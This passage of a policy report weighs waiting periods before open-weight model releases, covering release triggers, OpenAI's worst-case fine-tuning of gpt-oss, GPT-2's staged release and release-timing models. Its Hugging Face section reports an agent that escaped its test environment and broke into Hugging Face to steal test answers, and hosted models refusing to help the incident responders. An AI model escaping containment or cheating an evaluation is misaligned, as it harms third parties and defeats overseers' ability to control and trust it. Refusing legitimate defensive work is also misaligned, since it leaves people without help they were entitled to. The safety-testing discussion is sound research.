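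On this view, anyone who wants to restrict a general-purpose technology should first have reliable evidence of harm, as they would for electricity or the web. Withholding a model is also only one of many protections, since banks can block payments and laboratories' suppliers can refuse orders. Auditors need a model's weights to look for hidden faults, and specialists need them to adapt the model to local work. Developers have already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

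In August 2025, the commentator could write that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim is hard to maintain for hacking after Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The worry about dependence doesn't rest on it, though, and grows with the length of the gap. The commentator would accept outside testing before release and a documented decision, so even this case allows a short wait.

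Industry made a broader case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the open letter that Amodei answered. It was dated 24 July, when US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

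The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release, but they reject prohibition as the answer. This leaves open whether they would object to a two-month wait. They advise organisations to save the most powerful models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller ones elsewhere, which suggests that a narrow delay would do little economic harm. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A waiting period limited to dangerous models would not affect the models that he and the signatories agree should be open.

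### When postponement becomes loss

Supporters of delay can accept that all these benefits are real and reply that waiting only postpones them, while the harm from a premature release is permanent. In their view, a university that gets the weights in December instead of September has lost only three months.

But if the developer will publish in December regardless, waiting postpones the harm as well as the benefits, and the weights will still be impossible to recall. The reply works only if something changes in the meantime. Defenders might finish their repairs, or testers might find a danger that persuades the developer to cancel the release. If neither is likely, users give up three months of benefits mainly to delay the same harm.

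Delay can also cause users real losses. Someone responding to a break-in needs the model that day. A company that builds its products around a closed service during the wait may keep using it afterwards because switching is expensive. However, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes one startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

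If developers delay every open model by ninety days, users stay ninety days further behind for as long as the policy lasts. If only one developer waits, its model may be nearly obsolete when it is released. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and its successor's 100 days later. K3 would have been Moonshot's best open model for only ten days if the company had held back just that model for another ninety. A model delayed with no end date may never be published.

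### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest example of a need that couldn't wait is the attack on Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, with their usual refusals reduced, when an agent running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack.

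The response team first tried hosted models, which refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused "a large part of that work" (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

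The team then used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code, rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and attack data from reaching another company.

The incident shows that a legitimate defender can have an account with a leading provider and still be unable to use its model in an emergency. But nobody ran a matched comparison, such as giving the same record to a hosted model with its refusals lifted or to an older open model, so Commey treats GLM-5.2's contribution to the response as unmeasured.

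Hugging Face also had less access to hosted models during the attack than a well-run delay would give defenders. OpenAI (2026) has a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access for security work, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. The case compares an open model with ordinary hosted access, so we can learn little from it about a defender who had been vetted beforehand.

The case is more awkward for supporters of delay because GLM-5.2 had come out only in June. If its release had been delayed by ninety days, Hugging Face could not have run it until at least the end of August. An older open model might have worked, but nobody knows. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, advises defenders to have one vetted and ready before an attack. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey suggests that providers could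 instead give critical responders a private copy of a model, or an emergency mode with fewer refusals and close logging. Either would reduce what defenders lose during a wait.

### Why developers may choose the wrong delay

Commey writes a private developer's goal as π − χ*J*, where π is profit, *J* is the total harm from its release decision, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. Society bears all of *J*, and it also gains benefits that don't add to the developer's profit, such as when a volunteer uses a free model to find and fix a flaw.

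A closed developer earns subscription revenue and collects usage data for as long as it withholds the weights, whether or not the delay protects anyone. It doesn't bear the losses from attacks that outsiders could have stopped with the model. It may therefore favour a longer delay than society would. It also profits from a rule that delays its open rivals.

An open developer may instead release too early, because publishing can win users, set a technical standard and destroy the market for a competitor's product, while other people suffer most of the misuse. Making developers liable for misuse would raise χ and discourage hasty releases. It would do less to prevent excessive delay, since a victim would struggle to prove that an unreleased model would have prevented an attack.

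These interests were visible in the argument over the July letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, benefits when those models are cheap. The White House adviser David Sacks accused leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reports. Amodei denies that this was ever Anthropic's goal and opposes a ban. Commercial interest alone doesn't determine a company's position. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both still depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes.

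### Gold's reverse proposal

In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold proposes a law that would abolish the wait between hosted access and open release. Companies would have to publish the weights of any model on the same day they offer it to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still see unreleased ones.

Gold was answering Amodei's call in September for governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. Gold expects the leading labs to help write any such rules, because few others understand the technology, and then to benefit as the rules grow too expensive for smaller rivals. A duty to publish would be simpler and would cost the leading labs the most. Gold also thinks it would slow progress at the frontier. Companies would probably earn less from a model that anyone could copy, and so have less to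 spend on the next one.

The law would remove a closed developer's reason to prolong a delay for subscription revenue, but the developer could no longer watch how the public misuses a hosted model before deciding whether to release its weights, which can't be undone. A company could still avoid the law by keeping its best model for internal use, or perhaps by offering it only to selected customers, although Gold says there is "nothing in it to game or dodge". If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to either publish the weights or withhold the model from the public entirely. Withholding it would deny ordinary users even the hosted access they have during a waiting period today.

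## Deciding which models must wait

If a delay applies only to dangerous models, someone has to decide which models those are. A rule could select models by their size, their measured ability to do harm, their rank relative to the best models, or the risk they add beyond that of the open models people already have.

| Trigger | Who can check it | When the answer comes | Dangerous models it misses | Models it delays needlessly |
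|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or parameter count | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the figures | Before training | Small models that learned from stronger ones | Large models with no dangerous skill |
| Measured dangerous capability | The developer, and testers it gives access to | After training and testing | Models whose abilities the testers failed to bring out | Models that test well but give little practical help |
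| Rank relative to the best models | Anyone who can run the model | At hosted access, but it keeps changing | Dangerous models that trail an even stronger one | Leading models at a time when none is dangerous |
| Marginal risk over open models | Anyone who can run the same tests on all of them | Just before release, but a rival can change it | Models that each add a little | Models whose rivals the testers underrated |

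### Size and training compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how large a model will be, so a size rule gives the earliest warning. The rule can use parameter count or training compute, the total number of calculations used in training.

Outsiders can check a model's size if the developer publishes a few figures. *Inkling* (Willison, 2026) gives them for the first open model from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company. The model, also called Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per active parameter per token, which puts the training total at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. This estimate leaves out any later training and relies on the company's own numbers. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover Inkling only if the rule counted all its parameters,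 not just the active ones.

Larger models tend to be more capable, although Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so even a crude size threshold could exempt the smallest. But small models keep improving, so a fixed size threshold misses more dangerous ones each year. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) warned that even small open models might reach OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

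Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published Inkling's full weights but held back those of Inkling-Small, which is less than a third of the size, until it had finished testing. A rule based on size would have made the larger model wait instead.

### Measured dangerous capability

Testing a model for dangerous abilities fits the purpose of a delay most closely, but nobody can do it until the model exists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest tests so far. In it, 527 non-experts used a model to help them draw up chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, and 67 experts assessed the plans against thresholds the researchers had set in advance. After the developer made safety changes, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds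 in a retest.

Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the study measured planning but did not test whether the plans would work. The retest would also mean little for an open release if users could remove the safety changes through further training.

A test can also miss an ability that the testers failed to bring out. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

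The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. A rule that makes models wait until someone shows they are safe might hold back every advanced model, while a rule that delays only models shown to be dangerous will let through those that nobody tested thoroughly enough.

### The gpt-oss worst-case test

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights. OpenAI set the precedent in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are of little use once someone retrains the model.

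Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could do a lot of further training on an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

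For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it public and in-house datasets on biology and chemistry. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had a browser and a terminal loaded with security tools.

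The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and the closed model o3. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get by bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

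| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
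| Tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About level on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

The retrained model did better than the human expert baseline on the long answers but remained below it at finding errors in protocols.

Retraining improved hacking skills much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

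OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the decision to release the models with two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That comparison used gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models.

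Comparing the retrained gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had retrained would have exaggerated its lead. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the model by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against "a moving target". SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant for release.

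### What later open releases tested

In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on a Swiss open model, describes a version of the test that needs fewer resources. The team tested for misuse, such as making weapons or spreading disinformation, on both the normal release candidates and "abliterated" copies, whose weights it had edited to suppress refusals. It tested in five languages, including Serbian, in case the models behaved differently in a less common language. It also gave early access to a security company, the Swiss defence ministry's cyber campus and Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for nuclear, biological and chemical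 protection.

Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but not what an attacker could teach it. This may be a reasonable shortcut for biology, since OpenAI's researchers found that most of their biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. In their hacking tests, removing refusals would have revealed nothing extra, because the original gpt-oss never refused.

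Other developers' testing is harder to judge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to "robust safety testing" and staged releases, but Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than those he expects from American labs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access and the release of its weights. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open releases.

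No standard yet defines what a worst-case test must include. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can also merge models, prune parts of them or store their weights at lower precision, and that a safeguard may withstand one of these changes but not another. Even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may have withstood only an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. A regulator that requires a worst-case test without specifying the attacks lets developers choose weak ones.

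### Rank relative to the best models

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One at the same level would need standard tests, and one well below would need only a simplified evaluation.

Rank is easy to check because anyone with access can run public benchmarks, but it measures a model's distance from the frontier rather than the harm it could do. A rule that applied only to models whose hacking ability was within three months of the frontier would not have covered GLM-5.2, which Saxe considered a security emergency.

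The choice of benchmark can also determine which models must wait, since a model such as Kimi K3 can be much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. When a closed lab releases a better model, every open model's rank falls without any of them becoming safer.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Applying a marginal-risk rule means judging whether a delay would achieve anything, which requires the estimates of each group's substitutes that Commey calls for.

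The rule has a flaw that appears only over a series of releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose testers put the danger line at 80 points, the best open model scores 60, and the rule allows any model that adds no more than five points. Four developers can then publish models scoring 65, 70, 75 and 80. All four obey the rule, and a fifth developer can cross the danger line under the same rule. The baseline never falls because nobody can recall published weights.

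Wallace and colleagues warned of this ratchet in the study that helped OpenAI justify its own release, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether small increases have added up to a large one.

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable open model is already available. Attackers will download that one, so the delay disadvantages legitimate users while protecting almost nobody. This argument is hard to answer for a model that only matches the baseline.

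But the reply doesn't cover models that slightly exceed the baseline, and the ratchet works through those models. Each of the four developers in the example added five points that nobody had before. A new model that only matches an existing one's scores may also be easier to run or fine-tune. A version that fits on a home computer could reach opportunists who could never run Kimi K3.

A regulator could stop the ratchet by measuring every release against the best open model as of a fixed date. With the baseline held at 60, the model scoring 65 could be released immediately and the one scoring 70 would have to wait. This works until a developer ignores the rule and publishes a model scoring 75. The regulator would then be holding back models weaker than one that anybody can download. OpenAI's approach of combining a marginal comparison with an absolute limit has the same problem once a rival's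 model exceeds the limit.

Developers can also weaken a marginal-risk rule by counting hosted models as available substitutes. Open models are usually less capable than closed, hosted ones, so nearly every open model would then pass. But for an attacker who wants to avoid filters and logs, a hosted model is a poor substitute for an open one.

### Specifying the attacker

A model may help a beginner a great deal without helping a skilled hacker at all. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some used labels for attackers, such as "well-resourced", without defining them, while others described no attacker at all. If two developers test with different attackers in mind, their estimates of marginal risk aren't comparable.

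Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. It includes two worked examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a criminal group of five people.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts | Makes new breakthroughs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
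| Prior knowledge of the field | None relevant | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Lasting institution | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large, sustained facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These two attackers need different tests, even though a policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps experts plan a long project. The criminals know little about their targets, so a test should measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

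The taxonomy also shows that existing tests cover very different attackers. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with at least a million dollars of computing time, falls in the second-highest tier for money. The 527 people in the weapons-planning study represented attackers with little expertise, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

Judging attackers by their own technical skill can understate the risk, though. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result, which an ordinary user can then download. A reviewer testing what a beginner could do with an open model should therefore give the beginner a copy with the refusals already removed.

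Zhang developed the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University and treats the top money tier as preliminary, because there are few cases to base it on. The taxonomy doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Its most practical use is to make developers state their assumptions before they see the results, as medical researchers do before a trial.

### Tiered release

A rule can treat the models it covers differently. Özcan and colleagues, in a proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would allow more access to models with better evidence of safety. Most models would remain fully open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but would still be valuable to science, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, where people experiment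 with the model without receiving the weights. A model that nobody can release safely would stay unreleased, perhaps permanently.

The scheme leaves the thresholds for AI safety institutes to develop. One of its middle tiers gives credentialed researchers the weights, and a single leaked copy would amount to an open release. Another tier, a sandbox, avoids that risk but limits research that needs the weights themselves.

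Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model poses acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, so the developer can publish it. A yellow model gets restricted or staged access, and the developer may host it while evaluating whether to release the weights. A red model crosses a threshold for unacceptable harm, and the developer stops its release pending another evaluation.

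They would set these lines lower for open models than for hosted ones, and would also consider how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once defences improve, and a temporary delay makes most sense in that case. But they want developers to reach an overall judgement instead of testing each factor separately, so an outsider would struggle to show that a developer had put a model in the wrong zone.

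### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish Heron, a hypothetical model with 80 billion parameters that was trained partly on a larger model's answers. After worst-case fine-tuning, Heron scores 77 on a biology test. The best open model scores 74 after the same fine-tuning.

| Trigger | A model must wait if it | Heron's result | Must Heron wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Has at least 500 billion parameters | 80 billion | No |
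| Measured capability | Scores at least 75 in biology after fine-tuning | 77 | Yes |
| Rank | Is within six months of the best closed model | Five months behind | Yes |
| Marginal risk | Beats the best open model by more than five points | Three points ahead | No |

Some of these answers could change without any change to Heron. The rank rule would stop applying after about a month, when Heron fell more than six months behind, whether or not anyone had used the time to prepare. If the best open model had scored 65, Heron would be 12 points ahead and the marginal-risk rule would require a wait. If the developer had tested Heron only with its refusals intact, Heron might have scored 40 and passed the capability test.

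The size rule is the least suitable for the final decision, but it could help a regulator choose which models to put through an expensive test, as long as it also covered smaller models that had learned from powerful ones. Rank could be used the same way. The fine-tuned score is the best evidence of whether Heron is dangerous, and the comparison with the other open model helps show whether delaying Heron's release would protect anyone.

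Both judgements depend on differences of two or three points. Wallace and colleagues found an uncertainty of several points on some of their tests, so Heron's true score might be below the threshold and the other model's might be above it. The developer could run more tests before deciding. If they put both models above the threshold, delaying Heron would protect few people, because the model that most needed to wait is already public.

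## Choosing how long to wait and when the clock starts

A rule that a dangerous model must wait ninety days before release is incomplete unless it sets the starting day. A developer that can choose that day can shorten the wait without breaking the rule. The rule also needs to define when the wait ends, since this can depend on the calendar, other companies' models or the progress of protective work.

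### Three ways to end a wait

Suppose a developer finishes a model with strong hacking skills on 1 March. A closed model reached the same level on 1 January, and twenty software makers need to fix flaws that such models can find.

| The developer may publish the weights | Release date if repairs finish on 15 April | Release date if repairs finish on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days after finishing the model | 30 May | 30 May |
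| Six months after a closed model reached the same level | 1 July | 1 July |
| When all twenty software makers have made their repairs | 15 April | 1 October |

Under the ninety-day rule, the model comes out about six weeks later than necessary if the repairs go well, and four months too early if they go badly. But everyone knows the date, and a firm deadline gives a slow software maker a reason to hurry. Security researchers already use deadlines this way, and Commey cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on the best delay between finding a flaw and making it public.

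A regulator could choose the number of days by estimating how much each extra month would help. With Commey's baseline rates, the first month of a defender-first window adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success, the third adds 10 and the sixth adds 4. The right number also changes over time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, notes that the same number of days represents a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If AI development kept speeding up, a ninety-day rule would leave users of open models further behind each year.

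Keeping open models a set distance behind the frontier means that defenders always have a better model than the open ones, provided they can use the closed models. But it makes the release date depend on what closed companies do. If the closed company in the example had kept its model private until 1 April, and the rule counted only public models, the open developer would have to wait until 1 October. An open developer that reached the frontier first would have to wait for a closed rival to catch up before its six months began. As with any rule based on rank, the distance also has no fixed relation to how dangerous a model is.

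xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described a version of this rule based on its own models. Musk said in February 2025 that xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. The weights came out that August, about six months later. Since xAI alone decided when Grok 3 was mature, outsiders can't say how late that was.

If the wait ends when named protections are in place, a developer eager to release its model has a reason to help finish them, for instance by paying for repairs. This arrangement works badly when someone gains from the delay. A developer earning subscription revenue from a closed model could let the work drag on, and one software maker that never repaired its product could block the release permanently. If the rule requires only "adequate defences", a developer could declare them adequate whenever it liked.

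Combining the rules avoids the worst of these failures. A regulator could set a minimum number of days, list the protections to complete, and give an outside body a deadline to either allow the release or explain why more time would help. In the example, that body would have to judge on 30 May whether anyone was likely to finish the remaining repairs.

### GPT-2's 264 days

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (tiny by current standards), on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary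 AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI had not set that number in advance, and in February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the time between stages as a chance to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Each stage also let OpenAI see what people did with a weaker model's weights before it published stronger ones. A hosted trial can't provide that evidence, because the developer still controls the model.

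Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help that took, and how soon others might build and publish something similar. It also looked for signs of misuse, consulted experts about misuse it couldn't see, and weighed the demand for beneficial uses. It gave the two largest models to selected partners before the public had them. By August, four research organisations were studying them:

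- Cornell University studied whether people believed the text.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model.
- The University of Oregon studied bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model in a few months, but thought a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. In November it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Participants in a Cornell study had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May one. The small increase from the August model to the full one made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

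The other results were less reassuring. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own software detected about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of posts of either kind correctly, it will wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it catches.

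If OpenAI had promised to wait for a reliable detector, it could not have released GPT-2 that November. It treated detection as one consideration among several, so it could complete the release, but outsiders could not predict what result would have stopped it. The comparison of credibility scores is also weak because it measures each model only against the previous stage. As with a marginal-risk rule, each increase could be small enough to pass while the total grows large.

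Determined groups may also have had GPT-2's capabilities before the delay ended. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Other developers then released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

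### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It had promised the weights by a set date, without making that date depend on what testers or users found. In this respect the release differed from GPT-2's staged release, though it looks similar on a much shorter timescale. The British and American cyber assessment came out only four days before the deadline, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

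An interval like this has commercial value even if no one uses it to look for dangers. Until other companies can host the weights, customers who want the model have to buy access from its developer. Hosting companies also get time to prepare for a very large download, and the developer gets publicity from two launches.

A gap between hosted access and open release is a safety review only if someone is testing the model, has enough time to finish, and can postpone the release if the results are bad. OpenAI met these conditions in 2019, at least by its own account, because it had named findings that could change its plan. A developer can also do useful safety work during a gap left for commercial reasons, but outsiders can't infer that work from the dates. Moonshot again left eleven days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Repeating the same interval fits a launch routine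 at least as well as it fits a review that takes as long as each model requires.

Eleven days is also short for research on how a model affects people. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard time frame for staged releases, but says that substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A wait can also end early if the weights leak, and a longer wait leaves more time for that to happen. The paper gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted model in 2022 before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

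### Lengths that people have proposed

Some well-known proposals for delay don't specify its length. In February 2024 the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for advice on models with widely available weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) called for "precautionary friction", meaning "small delays and testing appropriately calibrated to the risk of release", instead of broad restrictions. It didn't give a number of days or a formula for calculating one.

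The group's 23 members included Helen Toner and Nathan Lambert, who have since put different weight on holding back open models. People who differ on this can agree on "small delays" more easily than on thirty or ninety days. The recommendations are more exact about what should trigger extra scrutiny, separating the property a regulator cares about, how to measure it, the level at which a rule applies, and the action that follows. If that action is a delay, the regulator would still have to specify how its length depends on the measured risk. The group also wanted a strong bias towards access and warned that trials of staged access could be slow, which are both reasons not to let small delays grow.

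In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) do propose a specific period, but for a different kind of release. They want governments to require every laboratory that deploys a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it, trained on the same data and then on the large model's answers. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, and the laboratory would have to publish the analog's weights within one to three months of deploying the large model. Researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the original, which would stay closed.

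The lag is mainly a deadline to stop laboratories from publishing the analog too late for it to be useful. Laboratories would use the time to add safeguards and check that the analog doesn't help anyone misuse the larger model. Upadhyay and colleagues would allow the full three months if the frontier model showed dangerous behaviour. The range is a compromise between safety work and timely research, so it only weakly supports a three-month wait before publishing a frontier model's own weights.

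An analog could also be large. For a closed model the size of Kimi K3, the permitted range is 14 billion to 140 billion parameters. The upper end is larger than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI considered capable enough to need a worst-case fine-tuning test. An analog of that size might need its own waiting period, and three months might not be enough to finish the necessary protections.

### Starting the clock at announcement

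Starting the clock when a model is announced would make the start date easy to verify. But Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that this would backfire, because companies would announce their models earlier and release worse ones.

Qi imagines two competing companies. The longer each company works on its model, the better the model gets, but whichever company releases first gets more than half of the market. Both would do better if they both waited, but neither can risk coming second, so both release at an early time, *t*\*. In Qi's numerical example, *t*\* is 0.38 and the best time for society is 2.64, in arbitrary units.

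A regulator then requires a wait of length Δ between announcement and release. Each company must stop developing its model when it announces it, much as a drug company can't change a drug's formula during review. Qi concludes that both companies still release at *t*\* but announce at *t*\* − Δ, so they release the weaker models they had at announcement.

In the example, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), and harm is the square of the distance from perfect quality, or e^(−2*t*). Halving the wait from *t*\* lowers quality at release from 0.32 to 0.17 and raises harm by 46%.

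Qi stresses that this result depends on development stopping at the announcement. If companies could keep improving the model, Qi says, they would release it later and in better condition. But neither conclusion follows from the payoffs that Qi gives the companies. Under the delay, a company that announces at time *a* earns

e^(−*r*(*a* + Δ)) × *v*(*q*(*a*)) × *s*

where *r* is the discount rate, *q*(*a*) is the model's quality when the company freezes it, *v* is what customers will pay for that quality, and *s* is the company's market share. The wait Δ appears only in the factor e^(−*r*Δ), which reduces the reward for coming first and the reward for coming second by the same proportion. It therefore can't change which one a company prefers at any given time. Both companies would announce at *t*\*, when they would otherwise have released, and the same model would come out Δ later.

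If the companies could continue development during the wait, they would announce early. Each could announce an unfinished model at *t*\* − Δ, keep working on it, and release it at *t*\* with the quality it would have had anyway. The rule would change only the announcement date, unless the required wait were longer than *t*\*.

If the clock starts at an announcement, a company can start it before it has a finished model. A regulator could prevent this by starting the clock only when an outside tester receives the weights that the developer intends to publish. Changing those weights later could make the test results wrong, but a strict freeze would stop the developer from fixing a danger that the testers found. Z.ai continued its safety work on GLM-5.3 after launching the hosted service, so development doesn't always stop at an announcement. A rule could allow safety fixes and require testers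 to repeat the tests that a fix might affect.

Qi's warning does apply when the rule doesn't cover a rival. If a foreign company will publish a competing model on 1 September, a company facing a ninety-day wait has to freeze its own by 3 June to publish on the same day. It may well freeze a worse model to keep up.

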